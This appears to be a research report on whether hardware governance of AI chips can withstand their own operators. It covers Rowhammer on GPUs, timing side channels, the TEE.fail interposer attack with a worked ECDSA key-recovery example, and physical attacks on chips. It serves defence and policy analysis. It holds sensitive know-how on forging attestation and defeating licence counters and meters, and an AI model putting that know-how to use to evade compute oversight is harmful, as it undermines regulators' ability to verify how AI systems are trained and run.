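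| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined another user's model |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, even with an IOMMU |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host without an IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that it could detect but not repair, about one an hour, and each forced a GPU reset. It also had one triple bit flip that it repaired incorrectly, which the researchers used to take control of the host with the IOMMU on. The detected errors were also useful on a host without an active IOMMU, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each one and the researchers needed less than 1 millisecond of that time. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the final attack took a few minutes at most.

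Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026. It recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more, according to OSG (2026), a notice to the administrators of a network of shared research computers. The notice also warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. The researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

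### Is the memory in AI data centres safer?

All these flips occurred in GDDR6. The chips that matter most for AI governance, such as the H100, use HBM, and no one appears to have published an attack that flips bits in HBM through a GPU. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A30, a data-centre GPU with HBM2, and found no flips. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Nvidia says the same patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e devices it tested.

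But the underlying effect also occurs in HBM. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) demonstrated Rowhammer on six HBM2 chips, using test boards that gave direct control of the memory. Some chips were much more vulnerable than others, and one had an undocumented defence. In other tests, flipping a bit in HBM2 took at least around 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. The newest HBM also has error correction inside the memory itself, which would hide single flips from an attacker but could fail when several bits flip at once.

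So HBM seems harder to attack, and a GPU's memory controller gives an attacker much less freedom than a test board does. It would still be rash to assume that HBM is safe. GDDR6 went from eight known flips to hundreds of thousands per gigabyte in about a year, without any redesign of the memory. But GPUThor also failed on every newer GDDR6 card the team tried, so progress on one model does not necessarily carry over to the next.

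### What would the owner gain?

An owner already controls the host, so taking it over gives them nothing new. The recommended defences also depend on the owner's cooperation, because the owner runs the server and decides whether ECC and the IOMMU are on and whether anyone reads the error logs. A regulator could rely on those settings only if the chip's signed reports covered them.

Access to all of the GPU's memory could be more useful in a few cases. For example, an owner with this access could change a meter's running total if it were stored there. Designers can avoid this by keeping such counters on the die.

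Workload attestation is a more awkward case, because the attack changed Nvidia's mathematics library after it had loaded into memory, and a hash taken at loading would still have matched. In principle, a developer could attest to an approved safety evaluation and then alter the program while it ran. The attacking code would have to run on the same GPU, though, and a verifier who insisted on approving everything in the protected virtual machine would have a good chance of noticing it. Whether GPUBreach would work at all in Nvidia's confidential computing mode is an open question that Lin and colleagues left for later research.

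An A6000 normally retires a row of memory after an error it cannot repair. To keep testing the same rows in the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues used a freely available tool to rewrite the InfoROM, a small store of records on the card, and the card no longer retired them. This may matter more to a regulator than the bit flips, because Petrie's licence scheme would be open to the same trick if a chip kept its record of used licences somewhere the owner could rewrite.

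The researchers also found that an owner could make a healthy card look defective, which they worried would allow warranty fraud. The ninth such error in one bank sets a flag that qualifies the card for replacement, and their A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. A regulator who removes "broken" chips from a register could be deceived in the same way, and should probably ask to see the chips destroyed.

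None of these attacks ran altered firmware on the GPU. GPUBreach came nearest, because it tampered with messages that normally come from the GPU's main control processor, but it did not change that processor's code. The closest precedent is still Temkin's attack on the Tegra X1, which required a USB cable. None of the Rowhammer bit flips happened on a current data-centre chip.

The firmware could still contain bugs that an attacker can reach from software, because secure boot only establishes that the code came from Nvidia. If an owner exploited one after start-up, the chip's measurements would still match an approved version, because the chip took them before the attack. An inspector would then receive a valid signature from a chip that was no longer following the rules. This would be far more damaging than any Rowhammer attack so far.

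### Spying on the neighbours

Software can also leak information between customers without changing anything. LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf described in 2024, let a program read data that another program had left in a GPU's local memory, including parts of a language model's responses. GPU makers could fix this by clearing the memory between users.

Timing leaks are harder to remove. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that separate GPUs in one server can leak information to each other. The GPUs share the host's memory, so when one moves data across many memory pages, the other's reads take slightly longer, by about 80 nanoseconds in one test. The attacker only times reads of its own data and needs no special privileges.

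The researchers used these delays to estimate how long a neighbouring language model's answers were, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. Because many models refuse in a few words, the researchers could also often tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. But the method failed on about a third of the new processes they tested, and a common production system with short bursts of traffic leaked too little to use. Placing customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

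Two cooperating programs could also use the delays to send messages at 20 bits per second. A thief who already had a 256-bit key could send it to the neighbouring GPU in about 13 seconds. But this method doesn't extract the attestation key, which should never be where an ordinary program can read it. The channel is also far too slow for anyone to use it to evade a rule that keeps groups of GPUs from training together, because sending one gigabyte would take almost 13 years.

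Flaws in ordinary software have been more practical for thieves. Cloud companies often run each customer's program in a container, which keeps it apart from other programs but shares the host's operating system. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could exploit the flaw to take over the host and reach other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix. The flaw was serious for cloud companies, but an owner who already controls the host doesn't need it.

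### More bugs, found faster

Nvidia fixes such flaws in batches. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes a batch from May 2026 that covered 14 flaws, some of them in software for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's 30 September bulletin covered 114. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, 98 of these were in the GPU driver package, and the affected parts included firmware. Nvidia rated 63 of the 98 as high severity.

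AI systems have become good at finding software flaws and may have caused the increase, but the totals don't show who found the flaws or how, and Nvidia may have saved up more fixes for September. People can still find flaws without much help from AI. The GPUThor team, for example, disclosed using AI only to correct the grammar and style of its paper.

Reverse-engineering like Gu and colleagues' work on the H100 is slow and needs rare skills, but AI should make it much easier. Makers who rely on keeping their firmware obscure will probably get less protection from it.

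A bank or a hospital could well benefit if flaws become easier to find. The maker can run the same AI tools with the advantage of having the source code, and customers will install the fixes. Makers can also support old products for a long time. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to continue security updates for three old GPU generations through 2028, when the GTX 750 will be 14 years old.

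Defenders are worse off when the chip's owner is the attacker. The owner can compare the code before and after each fix to locate the flaw, then leave the fix uninstalled and exploit the flaw. AI also speeds up this comparison.

### The owner who refuses the patch

Suppose version 12 of a chip's firmware has a flaw that lets the owner stop the licence counter, and version 13 fixes it. Rollback protection blocks version 12 only on chips that have received version 13, so an owner who refuses the update can still stop the counter.

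The regulator can have the verifier reject every report from an H100 running old firmware, because the chip's attestation key depends on its firmware. A chip that starts with version 12 cannot produce the key for version 13. The owner could get around this only by stealing the deeper secrets in the chip's fuses.

Limits on use are harder to protect with an update. Requiring the update before renewing a licence would not affect an owner who had already stopped the counter, since that chip no longer needs a licence. The regulator therefore has to get the chip updated before its owner can build a working attack. With Petrie's example licence, a dishonest owner would have less than six days after the release of version 13 to find the flaw and exploit it, whereas with a one-year licence the owner could have most of a year. Shorter licences are therefore safer, but they make honest owners more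 dependent on the regulator's servers and don't help against an owner who found the flaw before the maker did.

Rollback protection also fails if the maker leaves exceptions for old products. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives an example from Keras, a popular AI library. Its developers added a safe mode to block malicious code in model files, but kept the old behaviour for files from earlier versions. An attacker can therefore use a file in the old format to reach the vulnerable code, even on a fully updated computer. A chip maker would face similar pressure to make exceptions for customers whose software works only with older firmware. Raising the minimum version is also irreversible. If a maker raises it to version 13 and then discovers a serious fault in that version, it cannot let customers return to version 12 while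 it prepares a replacement.

Updates can't fix a flaw in a chip's permanent boot code, so makers should use AI to look for flaws in that code before they manufacture the chip. Some boot code, such as the Xbox One's, is short enough to examine line by line. The flaw in the Tegra X1 was a common type of mistake, and a careful search before production would have had a good chance of finding it.

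## Can a chip's signed report be trusted when its operator holds the machine?

An owner who finds no useful bug in the software can still open the server and attach equipment to it. In October 2025, researchers did this with under $1,000 of equipment, far less than most people had assumed it would cost. They copied a secret key from a fully updated Intel server, then ran GPU work without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. They did not copy a key from the GPU itself, so their attack would defeat some governance mechanisms but not others.

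### Two reports about one machine

Nvidia's protected mode relies on a TEE on the host processor, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts the memory of the protected virtual machine.

Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys that the H100 GPU and Nvidia's driver inside this virtual machine derive from a shared secret. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so everything passes through a staging area that the operator can also read. The driver encrypts the data before putting it there, and the GPU copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it. A counter that changes with every message stops the operator from passing off an old message as a new one.

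The host and the GPU each sign their own report. The host's report covers the protected virtual machine, including the software it loaded at launch. On Intel machines, a small program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave uses its own key to certify the key that signs the host's report, and Intel certifies the enclave's key. The GPU's report covers only the GPU's firmware and settings.

The weak point is the connection between the host's report and the GPU's. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) explains that Nvidia's report does not identify the virtual machine the GPU is serving. A remote verifier learns that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, and relies on the software in the virtual machine to have checked the right one. This is reasonable as long as the host's report is true, because approved software would only send data to a GPU it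 shares keys with. If someone can forge the host's report, the GPU's report proves very little about where the work ran.

### What each generation encrypts

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | Not encrypted | Apparently not encrypted | Unclear |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Inside one security domain of 72 GPUs |
| Traffic to the host | Encrypted, through a staging area | Encrypted, also through a staging area | Same domain includes the 36 host processors |

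HBM gets most of its protection from sitting inside the GPU's package. Ordinary server memory comes in modules that plug into slots, so anyone can remove a module and put a device between it and the slot.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are working on a method that may eventually eliminate the staging area. It encrypts the link in hardware and lets an approved GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly. Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's driver still used staging areas on Hopper and Blackwell.

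Encryption now slows AI chips little enough for a regulator to consider requiring it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on eight B200s with this protection on and off. It slowed well-configured models by about 1 to 3% when they were answering requests. Training slowed by 10 to 13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange results over the encrypted links. At that rate, a 90-day training run would take about 100 days. The tests covered a single server, so the slowdown could be different for a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

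### What the operator can still see

Gu and colleagues studied security by adding logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers and reading the H100's staging area from outside the virtual machine, as a dishonest operator would. They found six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

On the main command route, the system encrypted the commands but not the information around them. The operator could see which message the GPU would read next and how many pieces each message had, which sometimes revealed the type of command. The operator could not read or rewrite the commands, but could alter the markers that point to the next message, which might make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands.

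The other leaks were smaller. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so timing revealed something about their size. The GPU wipes its memory after use and sends a signal when it has finished. That signal is unprotected, apparently because the control processor responsible can decrypt data but not encrypt it. An operator might therefore be able to fake the signal.

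The most important route carries model weights, training data and the programs that process them. Nvidia keeps the code that handles this route secret, so the researchers could see it fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, but could not confirm that it encrypts everything.

None of this let an operator read a model or forge a report. For governance, the possibility of skipped commands matters more than the leaks. If a regulator's meter depended on the driver sending the GPU a regular command, the GPU would have to detect when that command did not arrive.

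### Same value, same place, same ciphertext

The 2025 attack exploited the way server processors encrypt ordinary memory. Take a single memory location where a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no". The processor encrypts each answer before sending it to memory, and an observer on the wires sees only the encrypted version, or ciphertext:

| Moment | Value stored | Ciphertext on the wires |
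| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | Q7 |
| 2 | no | M2 |
| 3 | no | M2 |
| 4 | yes | Q7 |

The observer cannot decrypt Q7, but can see that moments 1 and 4 match. If the observer also knows that the program always starts with "yes", then Q7 means "yes" and M2 means "no". The observer now has a dictionary for this location and can read every later answer without learning the encryption key.

Intel's processors use a standard method called AES-XTS, which encrypts 16 bytes at a time:

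C = E<sub>K</sub>(P ⊕ T<sub>a</sub>) ⊕ T<sub>a</sub>

Here P is the data, C is the ciphertext, E<sub>K</sub> is encryption with the secret key K, T<sub>a</sub> is a secret number that depends on the memory address *a*, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. "Yes" would have a different ciphertext at another address because T<sub>a</sub> would change. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so writing "Yes" to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) describes the method as a codebook and acknowledges that a physical attacker who sees repeated writes can build dictionaries.

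Sixteen bytes can hold 2<sup>128</sup> different values, too many for anyone to compile a complete dictionary. But the attack works when a program keeps storing one of a few possible values in the same place, as signing programs often do.

### From a dictionary to a signing key

Intel's attestation uses a common signature scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret number *k* and calculates

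s = (h + r × d) / k  (mod n)

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a hash of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, and *n* is a fixed public number. "Mod *n*" means that only the remainder after dividing by *n* counts. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which are public. Anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r  (mod n)

So *k* needs as much protection as the key itself, although the signer uses it only once.

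To calculate *r*, the signing program uses *k* a few bits at a time. It first prepares a small table of results, then looks up one entry for each group of bits. Suppose *k* is 11, or 1011 in binary, and the program takes two bits at a time. The table has four entries, so an observer needs a dictionary of only four ciphertexts. The observer sees the program fetch entry 2 (binary 10) and then entry 3 (binary 11), and so learns all of *k*.

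Suppose *n* is 23, *h* is 3, *r* is 5, *s* is 16 and *k* is 11. Then s × k − h is 173, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by *n*. This remainder must then be divided by *r*. Dividing by 5 is the same here as multiplying by 14, because 5 × 14 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 12 by 14 gives 168, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the private key is 7. The calculation is the same for real keys, which are hundreds of bits long.

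### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this principle in *TEE.fail* to attack servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They built an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an observer record the signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Their setup cost less than $1,000 and used second-hand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals.

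The equipment could watch only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight modules before it enables TDX or SGX. The researchers worked out which addresses belonged to which module and changed the operating system so that the data they wanted went to the module they were watching. They also controlled when the protected program ran and forced it to fetch data from memory instead of the processor's cache. An operator could do all of this far more easily than an outside hacker.

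They attacked Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave and recovered its key after recording a single signing operation. The machine had every security update and Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With the key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged report that passed with the highest trust status even though its software measurements were nonsense.

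The essay gives the attack time as about 15 minutes, while Goodin gives it as three. Neither figure can include the months of research behind the attack. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase so that it can be smuggled into someone else's data centre, but an operator attacking its own server doesn't need to hide anything.

The researchers then attacked Nvidia's protection. They used dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX, and forged the host's report. For the GPU's report, they presented a genuine one from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for running programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed every check even though their work ran outside any TEE. The researchers noted that they did not need to own a GPU with the protection, because they could use a report from someone else's.

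The researchers also attacked AMD's newest server processors, which hide a protected virtual machine's ciphertext from the operator's software but not from someone monitoring the wires. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine, even though OpenSSL's code was designed to avoid leaking secrets through timing.

### Which key did they steal?

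The stolen attestation key belonged to the host. Intel's design stores this key encrypted in main memory, where an interposer can record its use. On the AMD machine, the researchers took an application's keys, not the key the processor uses to sign its reports.

Nobody has shown that the GPU's attestation key can be stolen in this way. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the GPU can read the fused secret behind that key, and the GPU does not need to send the secret to the host's memory. TEE.fail did not read HBM, change the GPU's firmware or produce a false GPU report. It borrowed a true report about a GPU that was not used for the work.

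This leaves the governance mechanisms in very different positions:

| Job | What the report would depend on | Effect of TEE.fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location reporting | A reply signed by the GPU | None shown |
| Licence to run | Limits in the GPU's firmware | None shown |
| Metering | A count that the GPU keeps and signs | None shown |
| Workload attestation | Software in the host's protected virtual machine | Broken |

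A regulator who only wants a number from the GPU could leave the host out of the chain of trust. This would not work for a developer who wants to prove that it ran a particular safety evaluation, because the host loads the program and supplies the data. A meter that relied on the host's software to collect its readings would also require trusting the host.

Nvidia could make it harder to borrow reports by having the GPU sign a statement about its current session with a virtual machine. A report from an unrelated computer would then no longer match. But an attacker with the host's stolen key could still set up a fake virtual machine, open a session with a real GPU and forge a host report to go with it. The attacker would then need a real GPU for the work, but would still control the data and programs that the GPU received, so the host would still have to be trustworthy.

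A register of the GPUs' identity certificates would also help a regulator notice if one GPU signed reports for work on two computers at once.

### Three related attacks

TEE.fail followed three other attacks on server memory. Two of them used aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same physical location. If one address belongs to a protected virtual machine and the other to the attacker, the attacker can copy or replace the protected data.

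BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, made a memory module report a false size to the processor. The processor then used extra addresses that were aliases, meaning they pointed to the same memory as real addresses. Firmware can catch this by checking for aliases at start-up, as Intel's does before it enables TDX or SGX. Battering RAM evaded such checks with an interposer, a device between the processor and the memory, that could behave normally during start-up and create aliases later. WireTap, by many of the same researchers as TEE.fail, only read the memory traffic and did not change it.

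| Attack | Equipment and cost | Target | Most serious result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | Memory module with altered settings | AMD SEV-SNP | Tampering with a protected virtual machine that still passed attestation |
| Battering RAM | Custom interposer, which its inventors call low-cost | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Read and write access to memory that SGX protected |
| WireTap | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Theft of a signing key and forged reports |
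| TEE.fail | Under $1,000; 3 to 15 minutes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Theft of Intel's provisioning key from an updated machine |

Some recent Intel processors have an optional mode that stores a short check value with every 64 bytes of memory. If an attacker changes the data, the check usually fails. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't protect against an attacker who reads memory traffic without changing it, so it would not have stopped WireTap or TEE.fail. The check values also take up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

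### Are physical attacks out of scope?

All three chip makers exclude attacks like these from what they promise their TEEs will resist. Intel kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its reply to the researchers. It had published the limitation in 2021 and did not give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD gave Goodin a similar answer. Nvidia said that physical security, combined with protections such as TDX, reduces the risk to GPUs.

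For a customer of a large cloud company, this is a fair answer. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, and Amazon's and Microsoft's are comparable, so an outsider is unlikely to reach the memory slots. The company itself has little reason to attack its customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. In this setting the TEE protects against hacked software and careless staff, and the data centre's security protects the TEE from physical attack.

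Some marketing claims were much broader. Goodin found Nvidia claiming that its protection works against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and collected similar statements from more than a dozen other organisations. A regulator who relied on such a statement would have been misled.

The chip makers' answer fails when the operator is the suspect. An AI company under investigation employs the guards, and its engineers can attach the interposer. A cloud company is not necessarily independent either, since a government may be able to order it to cooperate in secret. The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the essay by Ritual's engineer. These letters demand records and usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer. They don't order companies to attach an interposer, but a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could presumably order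 companies on its territory to do so.

An operator may not need to touch the hardware. BadAML, an attack that researchers described in 2025, uses the tables that the host gives a virtual machine at start-up to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs and which can read and change the virtual machine's private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. A TEE can defend against it by including the tables in its measurements, if the verifier knows what correct tables look like.

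Intel first designed SGX, its TEE, for a situation much closer to a regulator's. It put SGX in personal computers, partly so that films could play without letting the owner copy them. That version mixed a new value into the encryption at every write, so rewriting the same data produced different ciphertext, but it protected at most a few hundred megabytes. When Intel moved SGX to servers, which may need to encrypt a terabyte or more, it switched to faster, deterministic encryption. The weakness therefore came from a choice about cost, and Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would still make servers considerably more expensive to own and run.

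### Can software hide the pattern?

Programmers can make up for some of this themselves. Chuang and colleagues suggest storing a counter beside each piece of sensitive data and changing it at every write, so that the 16-byte block never repeats. Every eight bytes of data needs an eight-byte counter, which doubles the memory required. Intel says random values help only if they change each time, because a fixed value merely makes the attacker's dictionary larger.

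Intel could in principle rewrite its signing program in this way, which would make the attestation key harder to steal, but other secrets would still be exposed. When the researchers attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data inside SGX, they bypassed Intel's signing program and took a key directly from the blockchain's own software. They used that key to obtain the network's master key.

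### Lists of approved machines

Most affected organisations have stopped accepting reports from unknown machines. Secret Network suspended new members and drew up a list of trusted ones. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In most of them, somebody signs a statement that a processor with a particular serial number is in safe hands, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the host's report. This also limits the damage from a stolen key. The maker's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so a key stolen from a server in somebody's basement would lead back to a processor that no such statement covers.

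| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Covers only AMD processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel processors |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a separate security chip | Adds another chip that attackers could break |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Somebody has to verify each processor |
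| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

These methods are at different stages. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, is a draft of Intel's format, and Intel has released a first tool for collecting the serial numbers. An owner can reset an Intel machine's identity, which cancels old endorsements and makes keys stolen before the reset fail a check against an up-to-date list. Sakurai has a working prototype of TEE Anchor that adds only about 5 milliseconds to each check. Proof of Cloud has started with human witnesses who confirm where a processor is, but its planned continuous monitoring does not exist yet.

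Microsoft signs a statement that a protected virtual machine is running in its Azure cloud, but Google had no equivalent for ordinary virtual machines with TDX when Ritual's engineer reviewed the options. Google publishes its start-up firmware, so the engineer could run the same firmware at home and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google's data centre.

All of these lists move trust from the chip to whoever signs the list. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. That is sensible for a bank checking whether its data is in its own building. But an ownership endorsement from an AI company would be little use to a regulator, because the company signing it is the one the regulator is trying to check.

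The regulator would need its own inspectors to sign the list, as in Proof of Cloud. Verifying each processor is a serious burden for a blockchain with members around the world, but one visit to a large data centre could cover thousands of AI chips. The list would show only that a machine was in the right place on the day of the visit, and the operator could attach an interposer the next morning. Location checks that time a signal would not catch this, because the server need not move. Inspectors would therefore have to return often or put the machines in sealed enclosures.

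### Have the chip makers changed the hardware?

The processors already in data centres will stay vulnerable for as long as they run. Intel told the researchers that no update can change how its processors encrypt memory, and AMD planned no firmware fix for TEE.fail.

New designs had not solved the problem by autumn 2026 either. In an April technical paper, Intel rates its strongest memory protection as only partly effective against physical attackers who want to read or change data. The protection does not stop an attacker who records old ciphertext and puts it back later. In September, Sakurai called it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build open hardware that would resist its own operator, but one of the main components alone is a four-year research programme.

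Nvidia's Rubin brings the GPUs and host processors of a whole rack into one security domain. This could eventually allow a stronger link between the host's report and the GPU's, since Nvidia designs both chips. But the same weakness could remain if the host processor keeps its secrets in memory outside its package and encrypts them deterministically. Before a regulator accepts workload reports from Rubin, it should ask Nvidia how the host's memory encryption works and have independent researchers test that encryption with an interposer.

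## What does it cost to attack one chip, and ten thousand?

TEE.fail cost under $1,000 because Intel's attestation key passed through memory wires outside the processor. An AI accelerator's attestation key stays on the die, so an owner who wants it must attack the chip itself. The owner can measure the chip for months, open it up, practise on spares, and glitch its voltage as console hackers did. A regulator mainly needs to know whether the owner must repeat all this work for every chip.

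Most public knowledge of such attacks comes from smartcards, the small security chips in bank cards and phone SIMs. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security textbook (Anderson, 2020), covers about thirty years of these attacks. Many of the best attacks came from pirates who wanted to copy the cards that unlocked satellite TV channels.

### Listening to the chip

The power a chip draws varies slightly with the data it is processing. In power analysis, an attacker records these variations while the chip uses its secret key on many known messages. For each possible value of one small part of the key, the attacker then calculates how the power should have varied. The value that best fits the recordings is probably correct. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, but an attacker who can test it one byte at a time needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

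When Paul Kocher announced this method in 1998, every smartcard on the market was highly vulnerable to it. The attack requires measuring equipment and skill but leaves the chip intact.

Electromagnetic emissions leak information in a similar way. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used them to attack Nvidia GPUs in *Kraken*. They held a probe over a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board, and extracted weights from a two-layer neural network. A GPU does many calculations at once, which blurs the signal, so they modelled the energy use of 32 parallel threads together. They also picked up emissions from an RTX 4090 gaming card 100 centimetres away, through glass, but their work on extracting weights at that distance was only exploratory.

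They targeted model weights, not keys. A GPU signs its reports on a small security processor, which is surrounded by billions of other transistors and may have its own defences. But the owner could keep the rest of the chip idle and request as many signatures as the firmware allows.

### Reading and cutting the circuits

Other attacks require opening the package. Many large processors are mounted face down, with the back of the silicon towards the heat sink, and Horvath and colleagues note that an attacker can easily expose the die in such a package. Exposing the die is riskier on an AI accelerator because the dense packaging makes damage likely.

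On early smartcards, attackers touched a fine needle to one of the wires between processor and memory. Recording the signal on that wire could be enough to reconstruct a key. Modern wires are much smaller and lie under many layers of metal, so researchers turned to lasers. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared laser shone through the back of a chip can reveal whether a transistor is on or off.

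*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes an experiment that extracted a key in this way from an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, made with a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Lower numbers mean smaller circuits, and at 7 nanometres and below, individual gates (the small groups of transistors that perform one logical step) are very difficult to make out. The H100 is made with a 4-nanometre-class process.

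A focused ion beam can cut a wire inside a chip or add a new one. An attacker could use it to disconnect a licence check or bring a hidden signal to the surface. Anderson says such machines can work at a scale below 10 nanometres. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that the most common type is too coarse to edit chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. More precise machines exist, but a mistake could ruin the chip.

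An attacker can also grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer and reconstruct the circuit. Anderson puts the price at 30 cents a gate from Chinese laboratories, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. At that rate, mapping all 80 billion transistors in an H100 would cost about $6 billion, assuming four transistors to a gate, but an attacker doesn't need to map thousands of identical arithmetic units. Mapping a security processor would cost $300,000 if it had a million gates, a size chosen only for illustration. The price for a 4-nanometre chip is probably much higher.

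The same layer-by-layer approach destroys the chip but can reveal which fuses the manufacturer has burned, and the H100 keeps its permanent secret in fuses. Manufacturers can scramble the stored value so that seeing the fuses is not enough to recover the secret.

### Working around the die

Some attacks replace the parts around the die without touching the die itself. In 2016, the FBI said it could not unlock an iPhone 5c without Apple's help, because the phone locked after ten wrong PINs. Anderson describes how his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov got round this limit within about five months. He unsoldered the phone's memory chip, copied it, tried half a dozen PINs and then restored the original contents so he could guess again. An AI chip that kept its record of used licences in a separate memory chip could have the same weakness.

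Cutting a chip off from the outside world can be easier still. Some early pay-TV companies gave every new customer all the channels, then broadcast messages to switch off the ones they hadn't paid for. Pirates sold a device that sat between the card and the decoder and discarded those messages. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to AI chips in a shielded building with no internet connection, so his design uses licences that need renewing.

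The owner can also interfere with how a chip keeps time. Early smartcards took their clock signal from the card reader, so attackers could slow the clock until their instruments could keep up. A licence that expires on a set date would have a related weakness if the chip got the date from the owner's server.

| Method | Equipment | Published cost or time | Likely risk to an AI chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
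| Measuring power or emissions | Probe, amplifier and fast oscilloscope | No figure for stealing an AI chip's key | Very low |
| Probing wires | Microscope and fine needles, available second-hand | No figure for an AI chip | High |
| Reading with a laser | Infrared laser and microscope | No figure for an AI chip | Moderate to high |
| Editing circuits | Focused ion beam | About $100 an hour to rent in 2020 | High |
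| Reconstructing the circuit | Electron microscope and image software | 30 cents a gate in 2020 | Certain destruction of the samples |
| Replacing a component | Soldering and board-repair tools | About five months to develop for an iPhone | Moderate |
| Blocking messages | A filter or a disconnected cable | Almost nothing | None |

The rental price for an ion beam is uncertain. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip with a model's weights built into its circuits, estimates that renting a laboratory with an ion beam and an electron microscope costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day. Buying the equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million.

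### Why are there no real figures for AI chips?

Nobody appears to have published a physical attack that extracts a key from a current data-centre accelerator or edits its circuits. The nearest examples involve Nvidia's smaller products and chips made with older manufacturing processes. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) finds that most, if not all, published physical attacks on language-model systems targeted ordinary single-die chips. It describes attacks on packages with several dies as equally realistic, but these are still a prediction.

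This lack of attacks is only weak evidence that AI chips are secure. Until the 1990s, smartcard makers had an equally good record while relying mainly on small circuits and secret designs. Attackers had little to gain, since someone who broke a SIM card could only charge calls to their own account. Then in 1993 a satellite broadcaster encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers in some countries could not legally buy. According to Anderson, this motivated many computer science students to look for weaknesses.

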